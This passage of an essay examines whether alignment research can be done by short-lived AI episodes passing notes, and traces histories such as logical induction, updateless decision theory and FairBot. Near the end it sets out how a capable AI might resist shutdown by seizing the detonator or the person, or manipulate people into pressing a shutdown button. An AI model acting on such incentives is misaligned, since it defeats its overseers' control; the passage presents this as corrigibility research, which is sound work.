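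Yudkowsky also ruled out the easy way to satisfy the challenge, which is to have the agents follow the rules of a computer program that happens to be a powerful AI, just as Stuhlmüller's workers could run any algorithm. Only the program would then understand the method. Yudkowsky compared such an agent to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. He called this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces correct Chinese sentences from a rulebook without knowing Chinese.

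This matters for safety as well as for ability. Christiano wanted to build a trustworthy system out of trustworthy parts. Yudkowsky argued that if the agents do not understand what the whole system is designing, their good intentions cannot guide it, because they cannot tell whether anyone is using the method for good or ill. He also saw a severe obstacle to copying people at all, since an AI that could imitate them faithfully enough would already be dangerously powerful. He doubted the system's ability too. A civilisation of long-lived Christianos would ease those doubts somewhat, but he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

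He added an example from the board game Go, in which a network's moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer. A developer trains a second network to go straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 rounds, and then runs it further. If the original network cannot keep improving however long it runs, neither can a series of networks trained this way, because nothing outside the networks indicates which moves are better. The Go program AlphaGo did not have this limit because every game ended in a win or a loss. A relay of conceptual researchers has no such score, so it can only get as far as its members' judgement would eventually take them.

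Christiano agreed that his method could do no better than letting a person think for as long as she liked. He did not consider this a serious limit, because he thought that people, including those with only a short time, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. He also agreed that well-meaning agents could carry out a harmful process without understanding it, and that his approach would then face its original problem again. He had never assumed that a system of safe parts is automatically safe. He wanted to start with weak agents that were not pursuing anything harmful, and to combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing harmful goals.

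He suggested testing the one-day agents by experiment. He could not literally test whether they could invent a new algorithm with the AI of 2018, but he expected short-lived agents to manage tasks he thought were even harder. Before running the experiment, he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what would and would not work. He thought they disagreed about how far people can break up cognitive work, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which their predictions differed.

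That was a reasonable way to advance the argument, but it did not answer the question, because Christiano never described the steps by which the agents would get from algebra to the new method. Stuhlmüller, presenting Ought's project the same year, named almost the same difficulty as one of the hardest for his side. A person halfway through a mathematics textbook has solved many easier problems and built up concepts and habits from them. Workers solving the next problem in 15-minute pieces would need a written substitute for that practice. He suggested translating the relevant parts of the book into detailed structures that later workers could query, but said he was not entirely sure how to do it.

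The challenge partly no longer applies to today's AI assistants, because a current language model begins every episode already knowing calculus and much else, and has to learn only what is new to the project. It still applies if a new framework is so unfamiliar that learning it from notes takes an entire episode or more, which leaves no useful time in the arithmetic above. Nobody in the exchange estimated how long it takes to learn a framework compared with inventing it. If a framework that took ten years to invent takes a day to learn, a relay of day-long episodes needs only modest help, perhaps a better textbook or slightly longer episodes.

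Christiano's repeated training is another possible solution. A model trained on earlier workers' discoveries would start its next episode with the new concepts already learned, as current models start with calculus. But under the definition used here, the worker would then keep more than the written record. Developers would have to decide whether such training still respects the short-episode restriction, since knowledge would build up inside the model over the whole project.

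### Firms, specialists and copies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that companies have already tried factored cognition in ordinary work and that it fails. He deliberately wrote the argument as a one-sided rant and warned readers that his considered views were milder. He observed that companies have strong reasons to divide problems well, yet people who have worked in them rarely think that companies do so. He blamed a shortage of coordination, the effort of keeping many people's work consistent, and a shortage of good interfaces, by which he meant ways for people to exchange what they need without learning each other's jobs.

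A business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together illustrate the second shortage. The owner knows roughly what she wants but little about the law, while the lawyer doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would produce a much better contract than the pair. He has seen the same problem between product designers and programmers, and between mortgage salesmen and their customers, even when everyone meant well. People have had centuries to look for a general solution and stood to make plenty of money from one, but he doesn't think they have found it.

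One reader objected that large companies achieve things that individuals cannot. Wentworth answered that a hundred people also put in a hundred times as many hours, whereas the question for factored cognition is whether the group can succeed when no member does a large share of the thinking. He accepted that people divide some problems well, as in assembly lines and competitive markets, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he objected that an alignment strategy built on division must divide almost everything, including every subproblem of every subproblem, and that a single failure could ruin it.

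Another reader, who had worked on many engineering teams, explained why such failures happen. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only if they talk constantly and come to know mostly the same things. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and nobody notices this unless one person knows about both. In his view, the project would collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

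Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory and AI safety, questioned whether evidence from firms applies to HCH. In the economic theories he had studied, organisations are inefficient because people want different things. Without that assumption, he argued, most of the costs of doing business disappear, and it is unclear why large companies exist when everyone could trade as independent contractors. The copies of one person in HCH share the same aims, so they have no reason to exaggerate their contribution or hide a mistake to win promotion. The cost of their labour also hardly matters, since there can be any number of them.

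Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature: companies use prices to learn how costly things are, and they would need that information even if all their employees had the same goal. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant in the discussion supported him with an example from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. A group of housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about outings, until they agreed that each person would estimate the infection risk of an outing and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The housemates already trusted one another to be honest, but the payments still saved a great deal of discussion because no one could easily tell how much an outing was worth to someone else.

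Wentworth also worried that, even if no worker is selfish, someone in a huge tree may ignore her subquestion and send back an urgent, persuasive message for the person at the top. A colleague persuaded by it then passes it on. With enough workers, the messages that reach the top will be the ones people most like to repeat, whether or not they are true. A chain of notes could have a milder form of this problem. If each worker keeps the parts that strike her as insightful, an attractive mistake may outlast a dull but correct warning.

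Wei Dai conceded that his economic theories might be wrong, and he was sceptical of HCH for other reasons. But he did not think Wentworth had explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not overcome the problems of real organisations. Wentworth's startups had more or less shared goals, but not unlimited labour.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that a group of copies can put a lot of effort into developing one good procedure for working together, and then every copy knows it. In a company, the effort of teaching such a procedure rises with the number of employees. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if this is why copies would succeed where companies fail, supporters of the approach should make it central to their proposals and test it on people. Ought had already run some experiments with people working in short turns, and Wentworth read the results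 as confirming his view.

The contract example suggests that Wentworth's argument only partly applies when the workers are successive episodes of one model. The owner and the lawyer want the same contract, so their difficulty is one of information, which Wei Dai's point about interests does not remove. But they also have different educations, while two episodes of one model have had the same training. No company has employees that alike, so experience with companies is a poor guide to how much the notes between episodes must contain.

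Wentworth's standard is also stricter than an AI assistant has to meet. He was judging a strategy that had to solve all of alignment by dividing it up, so one indivisible subproblem was enough to make it fail. A researcher who uses assistants in short episodes can keep such a subproblem for herself and delegate the rest. Like the business owner, she would then have a half-formed idea of what she wants and a capable helper who has never heard of it, and she would have to explain it again in every episode.

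## How logical induction was found, 2013 to 2016

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published it through MIRI in September 2016. Its history is useful for testing the arguments about long and short chains of reasoning, because Garrabrant later wrote out how he found it, and many of the intermediate steps survive as dated posts and papers.

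### How to read a discovery history

Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* is a month-by-month chronology that he wrote because people kept asking him for one. It depends on his memory, and he admits that he can't recall exactly when he had each part of his first proposal. He also misdated the most important event in the story, then corrected the date to February 2016 after a reader suggested it. Readers can seldom correct a discoverer's memory of how he reasoned, which can also be misleading, as Einstein's was.

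Accounts of discoveries tend to leave out failures. Garrabrant's chronology covers half a year of failed attempts in one sentence. A few failures were recorded. Garrabrant (2015) described one failed approach in June 2015, in the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, because he found its failure "surprising and insightful", and he added a concrete counterexample a month later. People seldom write up dull failures, though a successor could waste just as much time repeating them. Whole projects also go unrecorded, because hardly anybody writes the history of a problem that nobody solved. We therefore can't tell from discovery stories how often a way of working fails.

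Written steps are also easier to find than unwritten ones. A post has a date and an author, while a suspicion that two problems are really one goes unrecorded unless somebody mentions it. A history based on documents will tend to show a series of handovers, and one based on memories will probably show more moments of insight. Both kinds of evidence exist for logical induction, so a historian can use each to correct the other a little.

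### Guessing about mathematics

Mathematicians often have reasonable opinions about claims they cannot settle. Qiaochu Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) gives the example of a very large number *N* that nobody has tested for divisors. Nothing about *N* is random, since it either is prime or isn't, but a sensible probability that it is prime is about 1/ln *N*, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

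Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain why in *Logical Induction* (2016), using a digit of π. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. In standard logic, any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be equally certain of the digit, even without having calculated it.

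Researchers who wanted a looser theory had to decide what would count as good guessing. Garrabrant's work grew out of two partial answers.

A reasoner has limit coherence if its probabilities settle on a coherent set as it goes on thinking forever. A set of probabilities is coherent if every provable claim has probability 1, every disprovable claim has probability 0, and the probability of any claim φ equals the probability of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". Limit coherence is a weak requirement at any particular time, since the reasoner could assign probability 1 to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until it finished running the program.

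The Benford test, from *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), uses a sequence of numbers that grows extremely fast. The first is 27 and the second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of powers containing more than seven trillion threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. All the numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, so a fraction log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301 of powers of 3 start with 1. An algorithm passes the test if the probability it assigns to the *n*th number starting with 1 approaches log₁₀ 2 as *n* grows, even though it has far too little time to compute the digit.

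A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the code. The generalised test prevents this by covering every sequence of claims that looks, to any fast program, like the flips of a coin with some bias *p*. More exactly, let *W* be a fast program, *k*(*W*) bits long, that picks out some of the claims. Among the first *m* claims it picks, the fraction of provable ones must lie within

*c* · *k*(*W*) · √(log log *m*) / √*m*

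of *p*, with one constant *c* for all such programs. The flips of a real coin would almost surely stay within a margin of this kind. No fast program can therefore find a group of the claims for which a better long-run guess than *p* exists, and the algorithm under test has to discover *p* for itself.

Limit coherence concerns how a reasoner judges one claim as its thinking time grows, while the Benford test concerns how it judges a sequence of ever harder claims, each in limited time. A good reasoner should satisfy both, but a method for satisfying one doesn't necessarily help with the other.

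### From a first idea to an ugly solution

In his first relevant post, in June 2013, Garrabrant asked how to combine different probabilities for the same event. He developed this into a proposal for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. The method was to repeatedly find a group of claims whose probabilities should add up to 1 but don't, and adjust those probabilities. He conjectured that this process would converge.

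In December Garrabrant described it to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at a local meetup. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to a proposal of his own, and Garrabrant later agreed that Demski's version was better. Garrabrant considers the meeting very lucky, because Demski was almost the only other person working on the problem.

They founded a small research group in Los Angeles in April 2014. They eventually dropped Garrabrant's proposal after noticing that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability it gave to B. Learning this should never make B less likely, because it rules out only cases in which A is true and B is false.

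In August 2014 they visited MIRI and discussed the abandoned proposal with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. At some point they talked about giving a distant digit of π a probability of 1/10 of being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant suggested the Benford test to the Los Angeles group as a project. The group failed to pass it for about six months. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, though he calls it "really hacky and ugly". It searches through short programs that define classes of similar claims, and looks for the probability that best fits how often settled claims in those classes have turned out true.

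### Subgoals that other people could work on

While writing up the algorithm around May 2015, Garrabrant noticed that the probability it assigned to a single claim might never converge. He altered the framework to fit both Demski's method and his own. He then had one algorithm that converged to coherent probabilities and another that passed the Benford test, and he next wanted to find one that did both. He hoped this would force him to use something less hacky.

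That summer he defined an intermediate goal, which he first named uniform coherence and later inductive coherence. Garrabrant's *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* post of August 2015 gave a definition and invited readers to replace it if it was bad. A couple of weeks later he published a better one, in an *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* post that he designed so people could start "with no background other than this post". It has three conditions:

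- The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
- If each claim in a sequence provably implies the next, the probabilities the algorithm gives as it moves along the sequence settle on some value.
- If exactly one claim in each of a series of triples is provably true, the three probabilities approach a total of 1.

The algorithm must detect a pattern while it is still working through the claims, which limit coherence does not require. For example, each claim in the series "arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof shorter than *n*" is provable, and the algorithm's probability for the latest one must approach 1, however long its proof might be.

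The August post has a note identifying its successor, which in turn has a note that the question is no longer open. The *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* post with the proof credits the result mainly to Fallenstein, following discussion with Garrabrant and Taylor, another MIRI researcher. The algorithm, a modification of Demski's, draws random programs that list claims, and accepts a program's claims if they do not contradict those it has already accepted. A short program can list every claim of the form "exactly one of these three is true". As the algorithm draws more programs, it becomes nearly certain to have included this one, so the probabilities it assigns to the three must add up to almost 1.

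People also criticised these ideas in writing. A commenter on the August post objected that the definition would force belief in every true claim, then accepted a correction and called the objection a "silly mistake". *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior*, which came out of discussions with Garrabrant, argued that Fallenstein's algorithm would learn badly from observations. *Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision*, by the same author, withdrew that argument as stated and reformulated it.

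The larger goal was public too. The August post asked whether any algorithm could be uniformly coherent and pass the generalised Benford test. The October paper on the Benford test ended with a similar question, whether an algorithm could pass the test while its probabilities settle on coherent values. Garrabrant hoped that an answer would require a cleaner method, but this hope was not stated with the question.

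In November he presented a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test, using "sleeping experts", which are rival hypotheses that assign probabilities to claims but can skip any claim. He joined MIRI full time in December and invented a harder version of the test, which his algorithm failed. In January 2016 he passed it using a lemma that Taylor had proved for another purpose.

### Gamblers

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant saw how to combine the two goals. He imagined the probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.50 means anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A gambler sees each day's prices, starts with limited money and bets only when she wants to. Garrabrant realised that limit coherence and the Benford test both follow if no such gambler can grow rich without limit.

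Suppose the market keeps pricing "the first digit is 1" at 0.50, although the true rate is about 0.301. A gambler can buy the opposite claim for 50 cents. It pays $1 about 69.9 percent of the time, so she gains about 20 cents a share on average. If she has only $10, she can buy 20 shares and must then wait for somebody to prove some of the answers before she can bet again. The wait could be enormously long, but the condition sets no deadline, so her winnings still grow without limit. To stop gamblers like her, the market has to move its price towards 0.301.

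Another gambler profits when prices are incoherent. If "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" each cost 60 cents, she sells one share of each for a total of $1.20. At most one can be true, so she pays out no more than $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. A gambler can also exploit prices that never settle. If a share keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents, she can buy low and sell high forever.

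Garrabrant told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office. The idea still needed a proof that unbeatable prices exist. The difficulty shows up with paradoxical claims, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A gambler who buys that claim when the price is below 50 cents, and sells it otherwise, makes money at every price.

Taylor pointed out that continuity could solve the problem, as it had in reflective oracles, an earlier MIRI construction for programs that reason about one another. If a gambler's orders must change continuously with the price, she cannot jump from buying to selling. She might buy ten shares at 45 cents and sell ten at 55, but at some price in between she does not trade, and the market can be set to that price.

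The same reasoning works against every gambler whose strategy a computer can produce reasonably fast (in polynomial time). Oscar Cunningham explained in a comment on Yuan's article that the published algorithm combines all of these gamblers into one super-gambler, who can exploit any prices that any of them could. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices leaves the super-gambler with no bet she wants to make. The algorithm finds those prices, so none of these gamblers can exploit it. Garrabrant and Taylor proved the core of the result on the day of the walk, and also showed that continuous gamblers are enough for limit coherence and the Benford test.

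The team then spent six months cleaning up the theory. According to Garrabrant, they hardly had to improve the algorithm, and the first version had basically all the properties in the final paper. Those properties go well beyond the original goal. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 features that people had proposed as marks of good reasoning about uncertain mathematical claims, though no computable method can have all of them. They designed their algorithm so that a computer can run it and fast gamblers cannot exploit it, which are two of the 17 features, and ten others followed. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

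The public record gives a different order of events. In April 2016, MIRI announced separate papers on inductive coherence and on the stronger Benford result in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), and asked whether one algorithm could do both. The two papers left that question open, but Garrabrant and Taylor had answered it two months earlier. When MIRI announced logical induction that September in *New paper* (2016), it described the theory as Garrabrant's attempt to solve an open problem from about six months earlier. Someone reading only the announcements would conclude that he solved it after April. Garrabrant writes that for much of this period the team was unsure whether to publish at all.

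### Which steps were short, shared or private

| Step | How long it took | Who else took part | Did it rest on private context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, 2013 | Probably months, part time | Demski already had a better version | No, since Demski got there separately |
| Dropping the proposal, 2014 | Unknown | Garrabrant and Demski together | No, the flaw fits in one sentence |
| Inventing the Benford test, 2014 | A conversation and some time afterwards | MIRI researchers raised the example of π | Perhaps, in seeing that this was the right test |
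| Passing the test, March 2015 | About six months | The Los Angeles group tried too | Perhaps, since most failed attempts left no record |
| Deciding to combine the goals, 2015 | Probably short | Garrabrant published the question | Partly, in the hope for a cleaner method |
| Defining uniform coherence, 2015 | Weeks | Fallenstein found an algorithm within a few months | Little, though Fallenstein knew the work |
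| Passing the harder test, January 2016 | About a month | Taylor supplied a lemma | Little |
| The gambler idea, February 2016 | One walk, after months of work | Nobody | Unknown |
| The core proof, February 2016 | The same day | Taylor supplied continuity | Little, since she could use the idea at once |
| Cleaning up, 2016 | Six months | Five authors | Little |

Several steps would have fitted into short episodes of work, and colleagues supplied two of the most important steps. Taylor's lemma was useful even though she had proved it for something else.

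However, none of the handovers went to a stranger. Garrabrant wrote his definition of uniform coherence for readers with no background, but Fallenstein had already worked with him and Demski on the modified algorithm. Taylor was writing a paper with Garrabrant when he told her about the gamblers. The record shows that a close colleague could take up a written subgoal or a newly explained idea, but not how well someone could have done with the posts alone.

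### Thirty-two months in one mind, or a series of subgoals

The discovery can be read as the result of 32 months of continuous thought, from the June 2013 post to the walk. Garrabrant took part in almost every step and chose most of the goals. Other people could read the final question for months, but he was the one who answered it. Demski and Taylor knew the problem well, but neither had thought of the gamblers.

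The 32 months are calendar time, however, and Garrabrant worked full time for MIRI only in the last three. By his own account, he had been pursuing the combined goal for only about ten months. He spent some of the earlier time on a proposal that Demski had already surpassed, and might have spent less on it if he had known of Demski's work. It is also unsurprising that the person who worked most on the problem solved it. If he did half of all the thinking that anyone did about combining the goals, he would have had about an even chance of finding the answer first even if continuity gave him no advantage. If continuity were essential, the chance would have been close to certain. His success therefore favours the continuity claim by a factor of only about two. The fraction is a guess, but it would have to be small for the evidence to be strong.

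On the other reading, the work advanced through written subgoals. The Benford test turned a vague wish for reasonable guesses into a problem with a definite answer. Uniform coherence did the same for part of the larger goal, and Fallenstein then dealt with that part. The October paper contained the question that logical induction answered. This reading fits the documents better, but that is to be expected, because written subgoals appear in documents.

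It also covers the step from subgoals to solution too briefly. MIRI explained in its April announcement that the methods for the two subproblems were very different and did not appear to help with each other. The solution did not come from joining them, and the published algorithm contains neither Fallenstein's construction nor the ugly algorithm of 2015. The subgoals may have helped mainly by showing Garrabrant what a single idea would have to explain. That supports the view that the work needed a long series of steps, since he could hardly have asked how to combine two results before he had them. It gives less support to the idea that a tree of workers could have divided the problem in advance.

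The work on logical induction was also easier to divide than much conceptual work. Once Garrabrant had defined the Benford test, anybody could check whether an algorithm passed it. There is no comparable test for a definition of corrigibility, and finding such a test might be most of the problem.

### What happened on the walk to work

The chronology does not explain what made Garrabrant think of gamblers. A reader called the market idea the biggest "non sequitur" in the story and asked him how much he owed to Dutch-book theorems, predicting that they had been between "very" and "crucially" important. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts it, and philosophers have long argued that rational beliefs should not lead anyone to accept one. Garrabrant and colleagues do name Dutch-book arguments as a key inspiration for their condition.

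Those arguments may have suggested the idea, but its main ingredients were already in print. The philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, had called for a weaker version of the Dutch-book condition that would suit reasoners with limited knowledge of logic. In 2012 Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had used a prediction market to design a learning algorithm. But the paper's survey of earlier work doesn't show what Garrabrant had read by February 2016. He may also have got the idea of using gamblers from the sleeping experts of the previous November, because an expert who can sit out a day is much like a gambler who can decline to bet. He remarks that the expert method was already close to what happens in logical induction.

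The record also doesn't show whether the walk mattered. The idea may have needed months of half-formed comparisons that Garrabrant never wrote down, and some time away from his desk. If so, a series of workers, each handing the problem on after a short episode, would probably have missed it. Or he may have just asked himself that morning what the two goals had in common, a question that one worker could have left in a note for the next.

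To find out, someone could give the posts and papers of January 2016, along with the older work on Dutch books, to a capable mathematician who has never heard of logical induction, and see whether she finds the gambler condition. Today's language models would be poor subjects, because their training data almost certainly includes the answer.

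## How decision theory, program cooperation and corrigibility were developed

Logical induction is only one case, and Garrabrant had exact tests for checking whether an algorithm worked. Over roughly the same years, researchers in and around MIRI developed three other ideas: a family of decision theories, a way for programs to cooperate after reading each other's code, and the concept of corrigible AI. They did much of this work in forum posts, so many of the steps have dates and authors. Each line of work produced theorems, but first somebody had to find a new way to pose the problem, which is the step that most resembles conceptual alignment work.

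### Updateless, timeless and functional decision theory

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. Many decision theory puzzles come from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A very accurate predictor offers a player two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. But players who take both almost always leave with $1,000, while those who take only the closed box almost always leave with $1 million.

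Updateless, timeless and functional decision theory all recommend taking one box. Under all three, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in the predictor's model of the agent. If the procedure outputs "one box", so does the model, and the predictor fills the closed box.

In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a computer science student in Moscow, posted a harder puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In Wei Dai's version, an AI has $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have handed over the money on heads. With a perfect predictor, the AI's expected balance is

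- ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050 if it pays on heads;
- ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100 if it refuses.

The predictor need not be perfect. Paying is worthwhile as long as it makes the favourable prediction more than one percentage point likelier.

An AI that sees heads and updates its beliefs in the usual way will refuse to pay, because tails is now impossible and paying only loses $100. Dai's AI still considers the tails branch and picks the output that does best across both branches. His proposal became known as updateless decision theory because the AI doesn't update on seeing heads. The agent in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory still updates before it chooses.

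Dai published his proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on 13 August 2009. He saw "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish his timeless decision theory soon, so he combined ideas from the forum LessWrong with a few of his own. People on the forum had been discussing Yudkowsky's theory without a text to read, and one commenter asked how anyone was supposed to understand the references to it. Yudkowsky posted the theory's main ingredients six days after Dai's proposal and released a paper in 2010.

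By that account, Dai's framing came out of a discussion, but it also had a longer history. *Timeline of decision theory* lists a January 1999 message in which Dai first described a theory later called UDASSA, and a March 2006 email that he later called "a 2006 proto-UDT". UDASSA deals with anthropic reasoning, or what follows from being one particular observer among many. The wiki page *UDASSA* quotes Dai as saying that it was his main approach to such questions until he gave it up for the updateless approach. So by the time of the 2009 post, he had worked on the subject, at least intermittently, for ten years. The dated messages do not show how much he thought about it between them, or which ideas in the post were his own.

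Other people were close to the same idea. Dai thought that Hal Finney had come near parts of the timeless theory on a mailing list in 2002. Gary Drescher, the author of a 2006 book on related puzzles, proposed his own theory a week after Dai's post. In November 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, posted *Another attempt to explain UDT*. One reader, who had avoided most earlier explanations because he wanted to find a theory himself, reported that he had been heading towards much the same solution. The framing therefore probably did not depend on something only Dai knew. But these people knew many of the same puzzles, and a good puzzle may suggest much of the framing.

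Nesov wanted to know how an agent could work out which things depend on its choice. In a summary quoted in MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), he later recalled that he had not understood Dai's post as an answer to that question. He found an answer for programs himself in May 2010, nine months after the post appeared.

Dai also found a fault in the first version of his theory, which chose an action for each observation separately. Suppose one copy of an agent sees the number 1, another sees 2, and they win only if they give different answers. If the agent considers each number separately, neither copy has a reason to prefer one answer over the other. In February 2010 Dai proposed choosing a whole policy at once, such as "answer A on seeing 1 and B on seeing 2".

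Much of the later discussion took place on a private mailing list. Drescher posed a new problem there in April 2010, and Slepnev made it public in May 2011. Dai proposed another version of his theory on the list in 2011, and Slepnev described it publicly in September 2013. As with logical induction, someone who read only the public posts would misdate some steps.

Yudkowsky and Soares released their paper on functional decision theory in October 2017. According to the review *On Functional Decision Theory*, they argue that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. The reviewer disagrees and thinks taking both boxes is the rational choice. Dai does not endorse the paper's approach either, according to remarks by Soares in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*. Eight years after Dai's post, even people who accepted the shared idea had not agreed on how to make it precise.

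### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets more than 2 points and the cooperator gets less than 1. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the usual prediction is that both will defect.

The prediction can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code. Several authors had already described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that such cooperation is fragile, because adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code ends it.

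Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analysed a more flexible program, called FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. According to the theorem, if a suitable formal system can prove "□P implies P", where □P means "there is a proof of P", then it can prove P itself.

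Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A implies B. In the same way, □B implies A.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can prove A and can prove B. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. From these two steps, □(A and B) implies "A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".

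Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate. The argument does not require identical code, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. It assumes that they can search for proofs without limit, but the 2016 paper extends the result to programs with limited computing power. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses the same derivation.

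MIRI interviewed many of the contributors for its history of the work, which gives these steps:

| Date | What happened | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Slepnev applies Nesov's technique to the Prisoner's Dilemma | After discussion on the private mailing list |
| December 2011 | Slepnev writes up a formal model of Dai's theory, worked out with Nesov | Public post |
| February 2012 | Nisan Stiennon, a mathematics student at Stanford, uses the model to prove cooperation | Public post |
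| April 2012 | Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician in Madison, tries to formalise timeless decision theory in the same way | Public posts, with little reaction |
| July and August 2012 | LaVictoire explains his attempt to other researchers, and Slepnev finds a fatal flaw | Conversations near San Francisco |
| September 2012 | LaVictoire repairs the flaw and begins a draft paper | Unknown |
| April 2013 | Participants develop a general class of agents, a program to check them and a better agent than FairBot | MIRI workshop |
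| September to December 2013 | Kenny Easwaran and Benja Fallenstein find gaps in the arguments | MIRI workshop, then work on the draft |

This work passed from person to person more than any work in the history of logical induction. Nesov and Slepnev each changed Dai's idea, and then Stiennon and LaVictoire each changed it further. Stiennon built on Slepnev's post within about two months. He may have worked from written sources alone, but MIRI's history does not record whether he and Slepnev had discussed it privately.

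LaVictoire's posts, by contrast, drew little response, and he learned of the fatal flaw only after explaining the work in person. Perhaps the posts left out something that he could supply in conversation, or perhaps few people had read them closely.

The main new framing was the *modal agent*, a program whose choice depends only on whether certain statements about its opponent's choices are provable. Because this definition ignores the details of the code, two participants in the April workshop, Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, could write a program that works out what any two modal agents will do against each other. The idea came from adjusting LaVictoire's agent, Masquerade, during the workshop, apparently in a short exchange among several people. By then, LaVictoire had already spent about a year on Masquerade, repairing it once and then finding that it failed his own standard of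 optimality.

Early in the workshop he gave the others a tutorial, which served as a spoken handover note. Before the tutorial ended, Paul Christiano had designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. Specialists could evidently absorb a year of a colleague's work and improve on it within one workshop. But Christiano had discussed the earlier attempt with LaVictoire the previous July, and people at a tutorial can ask questions, unlike readers of a written note.

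Barasz and colleagues credit the proof of the central theorem, that two FairBots cooperate, to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. MIRI's history does not date the draft or describe how Slepnev thought of the argument. He may have found it in 2010, when he first applied Nesov's technique to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Workshops were still fairly new to MIRI, which turned from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013 (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). They brought in people with other jobs. Only two of the paper's six authors, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, listed MIRI as their affiliation in the workshop version (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014). Most contributors to this line of work were evidently not thinking about it full time.

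### From a detonator to corrigibility

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI could defeat this by taking control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion by adjusting its utility function so that it expected to score equally well whether or not the explosives went off. In the forum thread *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a commenter struggled to see how such an AI would behave, until he realised that it would act as if it were certain the detonator would not fire.

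Armstrong later joined three MIRI researchers on a paper about the broader problem of corrigibility, which is hard because most goals give an AI system a reason to resist correction. As a simple case, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, took an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that would satisfy five conditions:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
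- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to do so.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

One obvious approach scores the agent on its normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button, and on shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its normal work. If shutting down earns 3 points, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it earns 20, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

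The paper uses a version of Armstrong's method to remove both incentives. Let *a* be the agent's first action, *N* its score on the normal goal and *S* its score for shutting down. When someone presses the button, the agent receives *S* plus a correction,

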